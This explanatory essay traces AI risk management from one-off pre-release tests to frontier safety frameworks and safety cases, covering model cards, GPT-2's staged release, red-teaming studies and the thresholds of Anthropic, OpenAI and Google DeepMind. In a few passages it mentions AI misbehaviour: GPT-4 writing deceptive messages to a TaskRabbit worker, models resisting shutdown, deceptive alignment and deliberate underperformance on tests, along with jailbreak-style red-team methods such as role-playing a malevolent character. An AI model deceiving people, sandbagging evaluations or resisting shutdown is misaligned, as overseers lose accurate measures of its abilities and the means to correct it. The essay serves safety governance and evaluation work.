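# How AI risk management moved from one-off safety tests to structured frameworks and safety cases

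## What an evaluation, a risk management process and a safety case each establish

AI risk management means finding the harms an AI system could cause, estimating how likely and severe they are, and reducing the risk to a level that someone has decided to accept. Most of the recent work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Until about 2023, the companies developing these models tested them for danger voluntarily and irregularly, and nobody had decided beforehand what the companies would have to do if a result was worrying. Since then, the companies have written policies that tie test results to safeguards, and lawmakers have turned parts of those policies into legal requirements. A few developers, including Anthropic, have also begun to write structured arguments that particular risks from their models are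 acceptable.

Evaluations, risk management and safety cases are easy to confuse because people speak of all three as showing that a model is "safe". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, distinguishes them. Its glossary defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts, before or after release. Risk management is the systematic process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and governing risks. A safety case argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. A hypothetical language model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks can illustrate the difference.

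### What the 40% measures

An evaluator can measure a model's success rate by picking some tasks (break into a practice server, find the flaw in a program), giving the model tools and a number of attempts, and counting the successes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a model safety evaluation and gives its guiding question as "is the model capable?" A contextual evaluation instead tests whether the model is useful to somebody. In an uplift study, for instance, two groups of people might attack the same practice target, only one with the model's help, and the evaluator would compare how many got in and how fast. CSET also counts red teaming, in which testers try to get round a model's restrictions, as contextual evaluation.

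A model can be capable without being much use to an attacker. CSET cites an uplift study on planning biological attacks in which the participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. Capability tests and uplift studies both rely on proxies, such as correct answers or time saved in a controlled exercise, because evaluators don't carry out real attacks to see whether a model helps.

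The 40% result could therefore reflect very different levels of risk. If the tasks are textbook exercises whose solutions can be found online, the model adds little. If the evaluator allowed only three attempts with poor tools, a patient criminal with better software would get well past 40%.

### Risk is not capability

Safety engineers distinguish risks from hazards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Its probability depends on who or what is exposed, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. The model's hacking skill is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and doesn't by itself determine the size of the risk. A strong hacking model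 that few people can reach may carry less risk of misuse than a mediocre one used by thousands of criminals.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, sketch a chain of events that fits the imaginary model. Moderately resourced criminal groups use AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, and then hold the data of small and medium-sized firms to ransom. AI help makes the attacks both more frequent and more successful. Some invented figures turn this into a sum. Suppose there are 200 such groups, each makes five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $100,000. The expected yearly loss is

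200 groups × 5 attempts × 0.02 × $100,000 = $2 million.

Now give every group the model, and suppose that attempts rise to eight and the success rate to 3%:

200 groups × 8 attempts × 0.03 × $100,000 = $4.8 million.

The model has added $2.8 million a year. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of increase marginal risk, the extra risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

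Neither line includes the 40%. Somebody has to argue from it to "eight attempts instead of five" and "3% instead of 2%", using evidence about criminals, victims and defences that a test of the model alone cannot supply. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capability tests show what a model can do but cannot by themselves measure risk, and that developers still have little guidance on how to use the results in a risk model.

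The calculation looks more exact than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create false precision. An average loss of $100,000 also hides the one attack in a thousand that shuts a hospital, and some harms, such as discrimination, hardly fit into such a formula. But the calculation does expose its assumptions, so anyone who doubts the 3% figure can challenge it.

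### The ISO 31000 cycle

Risk management is the routine by which an organisation makes such estimates and acts on them. The general reference is *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The guidelines suit any organisation and any type of risk, although ISO says companies cannot use them to obtain certification. The process has five stages: scope, context and criteria; risk identification; risk analysis; risk evaluation; and risk treatment. Ziosi and colleagues call the first stage "planning" and replace "treatment" with "mitigation".

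*Planning* comes before any test. The developer of the hacking model writes down what the model is for, who will use it, which misuses are foreseeable, and how much risk it is willing to take on (its risk tolerance). Suppose it settles on $1 million of added ransomware losses a year. Ziosi and colleagues quote similar limits from two older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not be more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Setting the limit before testing matters because a developer that has already seen the result could pick a limit that the result satisfies.

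*Identification* produces a list of the hazards, the events they could lead to, the consequences, and the controls already in place. The list would include ransomware, and might include a state agency using the model against a power grid or the model attacking a system nobody told it to attack. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety policies concentrate on what models can do, and cover less systematically how people will reach them and what other software they will connect to. For the hacking model that would be a serious gap, since the risk estimate depends as much on the number of criminals with access as on their rate of success.

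The developer first uses the 40% in the *analysis* stage, along with uplift studies, incident reports, usage data and expert estimates. It uses this evidence to work out the steps from capability to harm and arrive at its $2.8 million figure.

At the *evaluation* stage, the imaginary developer compares its estimate of $2.8 million with its $1 million limit and finds that the risk is well over the limit. ISO uses "risk evaluation" to mean this comparison of an estimated risk with the criteria from the planning stage. People in AI usually use "evaluation" to mean a test, which belongs to ISO's analysis stage. A company can therefore run hundreds of tests without ever performing a risk evaluation in ISO's sense.

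So the developer turns to *mitigation*. Checks on customers and monitoring of accounts might keep half of the groups off the model. The 100 groups that still have access make 800 attempts and succeed 24 times, while the other 100 make 500 attempts and succeed 10 times. That is 34 successful attacks, compared with 20 without the model, or $1.4 million of added loss. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and here it is still too high. The developer tightens the checks until they keep out three quarters of the groups, which reduces the total to 27 successful attacks and the added loss to $700,000. Under its own rules, it may now release the model.

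Ziosi and colleagues take from Guide 51 a ranking of safeguards by how much trust they deserve. Inherently safe design comes first, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For the hacking model, these would be, roughly, training data without the dangerous knowledge, then account monitoring, then a usage policy that forbids crime. It is uncertain whether the analogy holds, because filtering the training data seems to work for some kinds of knowledge but much less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. ISO notes in its definition of a control that a control may not have the effect its designers intended.

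The cycle continues after release. Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation run alongside all five stages, and the developer may have to return to any stage because of what they reveal. If police find that criminals are buying access through resellers, the "three quarters" figure is wrong and the developer has to start again.

### Why Guide 51 is the safety-minded version

ISO 31000 is an awkward fit for dangerous technology because it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whether good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. Under this definition, a rival's earlier launch is as much a risk to an AI company as a wave of ransomware attacks, and the company could follow the guidelines conscientiously while weighing harm to strangers against its own market share. The standard's broad sense of risk treatment also includes options that don't reduce the harm.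 For example, insurance against lawsuits would protect the developer of the hacking model without preventing any attacks.

Guide 51 covers only harm to people, property and the environment. ISO and the IEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, wrote it for committees that draft safety standards, and ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) already referred readers to it for safety matters. Its procedure starts by identifying the people who are likely to use or be affected by a product, then considers the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can produce. The guide's examples of such behaviour involve children, elderly people and people with disabilities rather than organised criminals, but criminal use of a hacking tool is also predictable. Ziosi and colleagues follow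 ISO 31000 for the outline of the process and give Guide 51 priority on content. In keeping with that priority, they use the term "mitigation" to exclude measures that only transfer or accept a risk. Standards bodies have also written AI-specific standards, mostly for narrower systems.

Guide 51 also defines a safe product as one free of *intolerable* risk, though some residual risk always remains. Tolerable risk is the level that is acceptable in a given context under society's current values. Bengio and colleagues instead define risk tolerance as the level of risk an individual or organisation is willing to take on. The difference matters because the developer of the hacking model chose the $1 million limit, but small firms that never heard of it will bear the loss. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.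 According to Bengio and colleagues, AI has no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a decision so that others can challenge it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The objective is a claim about an outcome, for example that the risk is below a certain limit. The argument breaks that claim into smaller claims and explains why, together, they are enough to establish it. The evidence supports the smaller claims and may include test results, red-team reports and expert opinion. The scope specifies the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the version of the model, who can use it and with which safeguards, along with the assumptions whose failure would void the argument. The reader presumes that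 the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A list of the good practices the developer followed is not enough, because the claim is about how much risk there is.

For the hacking model, the claim would be that release through a monitored service adds no more than $1 million a year to ransomware losses. The argument would cover access, attempts, success rates and costs. The 40% figure would be part of the evidence for the success rate, perhaps alongside an uplift study. A red team's attempts to open accounts under false names would support the claim that three quarters of the groups do not gain access.

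The case must also state what would overturn it. Suppose the groups with access succeed 4% of the time instead of 3%. Their 400 attempts then yield 16 successes instead of 12, the added loss rises from $700,000 to $1.1 million, and the claim is false even though every safeguard works as planned. A reviewer would therefore know to check the estimated success rate closely.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a stricter example that concerns catastrophes. In it, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The example includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and for some further training. A new safety case would be needed once the model exceeded that margin. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term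 systems. More seriously, Ziosi and colleagues observe that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and may give a false sense of safety where hazards are hard to model.

A safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas a frontier safety framework is a developer's standing policy on thresholds, tests, safeguards and decisions for all its frontier models. Safety cases are part of risk management rather than an alternative to it. Bengio and colleagues list them in the same table as model evaluations, among the tools for analysing and evaluating risk.

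### What "ad hoc" means

Testing is ad hoc when nobody has decided in advance when to test, how to test, what limit the result must not exceed, or what happens if it does. The developer of the hacking model could then run its test a week before launch or a month after. It could choose new tasks for each model, so that the results can't be compared, publish the 40% without saying whether that is a lot, and release the model regardless. None of this would break a rule, because ad hoc testing commits no one to anything. Such testing can still be careful, and a one-off test by good people may reveal more than a routine one.

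Later instruments fixed these four things one after another, and they kept the tests. Companies use capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their frameworks, and Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes an evaluation report among its evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. Because the later instruments mostly added to the tests rather than replacing them, errors in the tests carry over into them. If better tools would have brought the hacking model to 60%, the developer's estimate of criminal success is probably too low, its residual risk only appears to be under the limit, and its safety case reaches a false conclusion, even if the argument is well organized.

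## One-off tests before release, 2019 to 2023

Early efforts to test and document AI models dealt mostly with bias, abusive language and fake news. Each effort's usefulness as a check on a release depends on who decided to test, what they measured, what result would have stopped the release, and whether an outsider could repeat the test. The developers described their measurements at length but wrote almost nothing about what results would have led them to stop a release.

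### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model. The team, most of whom worked at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to errors discovered only after companies had released their products. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

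A model card has nine sections, including the model's intended use, the data used to test it and any ethical concerns. Its main content is a set of error rates broken down by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for Perspective API, a tool that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The smile detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The first version of Perspective API did worse on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" than on other comments, but its developers had narrowed the gap by version five.

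An outsider could come fairly close to repeating these two tests, since both used publicly available test data. But the cards didn't determine whether a model was released. Mitchell and colleagues meant a card to accompany a model after a review had found that the benefits outweighed the risks, so the smile detector's errors led only to advice on where not to use it. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

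### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. At first it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released two mid-sized versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and four partner universities and institutes did between the first and last releases.

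Two researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it write 20 continuations, and picked out the three or four most readable. Readers found the best stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real articles. Because a person had chosen the output, these results showed GPT-2 at its best, so the researchers ran a second study with an automated process. It found that going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, which gave some reassurance about releasing the largest version.

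OpenAI also built a detector that could tell the largest GPT-2 model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Attackers could make detection harder by fine-tuning the model (training it further). When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simpler detection method fell from roughly 84% to 76%.

The company also watched online forums where people might plan misuse, and found some discussion but no significant attempts to build anything. That is decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about state-sponsored groups. Solaiman and colleagues considered those groups the hardest to observe and the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2.

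OpenAI came closest to a stopping rule when it wrote that misuse "in the wild" would affect the timing of its releases, but it didn't specify how much misuse would cause a delay or how long the delay would be. Refusing to release GPT-2 might not have achieved much anyway, because students at two universities had already replicated it and one group had published its version. OpenAI's results were easier to reproduce than most developers' have been since. It published samples of the model's output, the detector's code and eventually GPT-2 itself, so anyone who doubted the results could run the model and check them.

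### Red teaming by machine and by crowd

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked that one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), nearly all at DeepMind, tried to find such oversights automatically. They had one language model write questions, gave them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a third model to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

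The rate of offensive replies depends on the questions as much as on the chatbot. When Perez and colleagues trained the questioning model to provoke offensive replies, the same chatbot gave them more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" (as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"). Neither rate measures how often the chatbot would insult real users. The flagging model could also be wrong or biased, and the test would not catch any kind of offence that model missed.

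The individual failures were more useful than the rates. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When asked for phone numbers, it sometimes gave real ones in the wrong context, such as giving a hospital's number as its own. Perez and colleagues found that one offensive joke appeared 546 times in the training data, and suggested deleting such material or blocking certain phrases. They were looking for problems to fix, and set no failure rate above which a developer should withhold a chatbot. Other researchers could apply the method to their own models, but would need access to DeepMind's to reproduce these results.

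Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported a large test at Anthropic that used human attackers. The researchers paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks, without knowing which model they were talking to. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and one of four set-ups: a plain model, a model shown examples of good behaviour, a model that drafted 16 replies and offered only the least harmful, or a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer.

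The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three set-ups showed no trend with size, as measured by an automatic harmfulness score. The models that filtered their own drafts were the hardest to attack, apparently in part because they gave evasive answers. Showing a model examples of good behaviour made little difference, although it had seemed to work well in Anthropic's earlier tests. Those tests used fixed prompts, which don't adapt to the model's replies as a determined person does.

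The attackers claimed success in about 35% of attempts, but reviewers often disagreed. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, the agreement between them and the original attacker was only 0.32 on a statistical scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Reducing the five-point rating to success or failure raised it to 0.49. To set a rule that stopped a release above some number of successful attacks, Anthropic would first have had to define a successful attack. Ganguli and colleagues listed that definition among their open questions, along with who should do the red teaming.

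Anthropic's researchers had worked "in isolation", with no shared norms for running such a test or publishing its results. They released the attacks so that others could analyse them, but noted that most organisations have strong incentives not to share such findings. The data had large gaps. No crowdworker had asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. The dataset also lacked a type of attack that Anthropic's staff had used successfully, which was to ask the model to play a malevolent character. Crowdworkers who asked for bomb instructions might not have known whether the answers were any good.

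### GPT-4 and the first autonomy test

In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to judge its answers. It eventually recruited more than 50, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and education. OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* with the model in March 2023. The card took its name and some of its inspiration from model cards but was far longer and covered much more serious harms. It reported that an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards gave more detailed guidance on harmful and illegal activities than the released version. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was not vastly better than earlier models, though it could make some steps of an attack cheaper.

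OpenAI chose the experts and the subjects, and admitted that its choices had probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. ARC Evals (now METR), then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested for a less familiar risk, that GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The team put the model in a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4 but not the ability to fine-tune them.

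ARC's preliminary experiments found these versions ineffective at the task, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously. This was limited evidence about the released model, because ARC had not tested the final version or done its own fine-tuning. OpenAI acknowledged that fine-tuning might change the result and that a reliable judgement would require both steps. It described this work as a next step and released GPT-4 without waiting for it.

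That makes it hard to say what purpose the test served in the release decision. OpenAI would presumably have hesitated over a model that could copy itself, but it had published no commitment to do so, and an inconclusive result evidently didn't delay the release. Still, the company let an outside group look for a danger that most people at the time considered science fiction, and it published the caveats along with the result.

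Outsiders had a harder time checking the findings than they had with GPT-2. They could test the released version but not the early one that much of the system card described, and OpenAI said it had cherry-picked the card's examples to illustrate particular concerns. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Nobody outside could tell whether a given test's questions had been in the training data. OpenAI did commit to independent auditing in the report.

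### The proposal that results should decide

Two months later, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and research centres argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) that such tests should have real consequences. They focused on harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which very few existing tests addressed. They proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause such harm, for example by attacking computer networks, helping to build weapons or spreading copies of itself. Alignment evaluations measure whether it would do so, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals nobody gave it.

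Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful ends itself. The developer would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended. The second requirement is much harder to meet. For example, a model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

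They also proposed that testing begin long before release. A developer would first test smaller or earlier models to try to forecast how the next one would turn out, then test the new model at intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the training run, find the cause, and change its methods or train a weaker model. Before release, it would use the results to help decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. It would then release the model gradually and continue testing afterwards. Outside researchers and auditors would also have access, and in a mature system a risky training run might need a regulator's approval.

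Shevlane and colleagues said what a bad result should lead to, but did not define which results were "sufficiently concerning". They left developers to write their own policies, which the first companies began to do later that year. They also did not claim that testing would catch everything. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could improve its performance considerably, so a test at its launch would have underrated its abilities.

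Testing could itself do harm. During the GPT-4 evaluation, ARC had used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. A badly run test of self-replication could let the model actually replicate. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested keeping some tests private, although this makes it harder for outsiders to repeat them.

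### A government tester

In November 2023, the British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began building a team to test frontier models. A public body with no product to sell could then choose which risks to examine, but it still relied on companies for access to unreleased models and for enough time to test them.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of roughly its first year, lists what testers need: a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch off other safeguards, access to fine-tuning, and regular conversations with the developer's technical staff. ARC had lacked nearly the same things. Without them, testers may conclude that a model lacks an ability when it merely refuses to help or they have prompted it poorly.

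To cope with short deadlines, the AI Security Institute divided its tests into three tiers. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they suggested a worrying increase in ability, staff spent another week or two on tailored attacks and closer examination. A large jump led to several weeks of expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. A false negative in the first tier could mean that nobody ran the more thorough tests, a problem the institute listed among its open scientific questions. The institute also designed its experiments and drafted the format of its reports before receiving a model, which left less room to adjust the method to suit the result.

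The institute published its testing software, Inspect, as open source, so other evaluators can use it. But they cannot repeat all of the institute's tests, because it does not want to reveal its full methods, even to the companies whose models it examines, and some of its work draws on sensitive national security information.

The institute considered the science too immature to certify any model as safe. It planned to define thresholds of ability, each linked to a specific route to harm, and to decide in advance which test scores would count as crossing them and so be too dangerous to accept without further safeguards. It had only begun this work at the time of its early lessons.

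## Capability thresholds tied to safeguards, 2023 to 2025

By then, AI companies had begun to set such thresholds for themselves. The idea came from ARC Evals, the team that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. The team proposed that developers should state in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for their existing safeguards, and what they would do if a model acquired them. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the idea. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three policies have different names, but all are frontier safety frameworks.

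The developer of the imaginary hacking model had to estimate how many criminals would use it, how often they would attack and how often they would succeed. With a framework, a developer does most of its reasoning before the model exists. It starts with a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to a given harm. The capability threshold is what the model would have to be able to do for those steps to work. The developer then picks a test that should give a warning before a model reaches the threshold, lists the safeguards required by that point, names the person who decides, and promises to stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

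A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk estimate, but it is cruder because it leaves out factors that greatly affect risk, such as how many criminals have access to a model that can hack.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which took effect on 19 September, covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that were directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-1 was for models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't much use to an attacker, including Claude 2, Anthropic's best model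 at the time.

A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to detect early signs of self-replication. Anthropic counted what a model could do after further training and with better tools, as long as these cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. A thief could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals within that budget, so refusals did not lower its level.

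Anthropic promised two sets of safeguards for ASL-3 models. Before training one, it would secure the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and even states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it would have leading experts on weapons and hacking try to break the model's safeguards, probably for at least many dozens of hours per subject. Anthropic could release the model only if the experts failed to extract help that would significantly enable a catastrophe, whereas its 2022 tests with crowdworkers had not made release depend on the results.

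Anthropic didn't define ASL-4, and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define each level before training models at the level below.

### Testing at every fourfold increase

A model can reach a dangerous level of capability between tests, especially during a long training run. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a run. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so a company that doubles its training efficiency doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

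Anthropic also designed the tests to trigger early. It aimed for a model to need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous as to set off the warning. Suppose the warning comes at 100 units and the danger at 600. If Anthropic tests after every fourfold increase, the worst case is that a model passes a test at 99 units and isn't tested again until 396. The second test sets off the warning, and effective compute can still grow by half before it reaches 600, so staff have time to finish their tests while training continues. With a sixfold interval, the second test would come at 594, leaving almost no time.

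The 600 is the least certain number in this scheme. Nobody can measure where the danger begins before a model gets there, so Anthropic could aim for a sixfold buffer but couldn't verify that it had one. Anthropic acknowledged that a partly trained model's performance might not rise in proportion to compute, and that no test could establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

After a warning, Anthropic would switch on the security measures for the next level, if they were ready, and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate. If the investigation found that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new test, amend the policy and resume. If the model was close to having dangerous capabilities, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold,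 the company would lock down the weights at once and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A test designed to trigger early will produce false alarms, so Anthropic needed a way to dismiss them. But the people deciding whether an alarm was false would work for Anthropic, which would have an incentive to resume training an expensive, half-trained model.

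### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped the lower two because they had played no role in the company's actual work. It also introduced five criteria for deciding which risks to track closely:

- OpenAI can identify a plausible route by which frontier AI would lead to the harm.
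- Tests can measure the abilities that matter for it.
- The harm is severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- It is "net new", in that the same people could not cause it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

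OpenAI decided that three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion, which it thought did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", partly because it could not study them fully without classified information. It also moved self-replication, which Anthropic had made one of the two routes to ASL-3, because the threat models for it weren't mature enough.

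The second criterion is the most debatable, because it keeps a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for from becoming a tracked category, however severe it might be. OpenAI did attach some consequences to its research categories. For example, if it found that a model could deliberately underperform in tests, it would have to work around this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

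A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level when it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. In self-improvement, a High model would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level would be OpenAI making generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

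OpenAI required a High model to have security controls during development and safeguards before release. A Critical model would also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI intended to release it. The company had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so for all three categories it called for halting further development until it had.

OpenAI ran automated tests to find out which capability level a model had reached, and set in advance the scores that would suggest it had crossed a threshold. It could follow these tests with "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. Staff would put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model was over a threshold, they would also describe the protections and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.

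In the second report, OpenAI planned to measure each safeguard separately, for instance by counting how many accounts a red team could open without detection. It had previously rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, a method it now called flawed. A low score on such a test may only show that the model refused those particular questions, and a determined attacker would rephrase them.

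### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists its four domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 2.0 followed in February 2025 and, according to its AGORA entry, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. By version 3.0, in September 2025, the company had added harmful manipulation, months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, was the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026.

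The central term throughout is the Critical Capability Level, the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, pairs these levels with "alert thresholds", designed to trigger an alert if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. They serve the same purpose as Anthropic's sixfold buffer but don't use a fixed ratio. Google DeepMind may test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress speeds up, and may raise the threshold if an alert proves premature.

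Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that arise before a model reaches a critical level. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies a higher security standard for misuse risks as a second main change. The standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the levels. When a model reaches a critical level, the company uses a safety case to help assess the remaining risk.

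### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic became the first of the three to apply its next level of safeguards under the scheme it had announced in 2023. It had started preparing after the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which remained at AI Safety Level 2 but did somewhat better than earlier models on biological tests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger safeguards whether or not tests proved them necessary. The company wanted them ready before it needed them, and expected the first attempt to have faults.

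Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was then in force. Its relevant threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons because they could do the most damage.

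Most of its tests were "rule-out" tests, which a model without the dangerous ability should fail. A good score on one removes a reason for reassurance but doesn't prove the model is dangerous. Proving that would take "rule-in" tests, which are harder to run because they usually involve human volunteers. For some time, a model can therefore score too well to be ruled out without having been shown to be over the threshold.

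Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Access to Opus 4 therefore multiplied the average score by 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of five, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would add significant risk.

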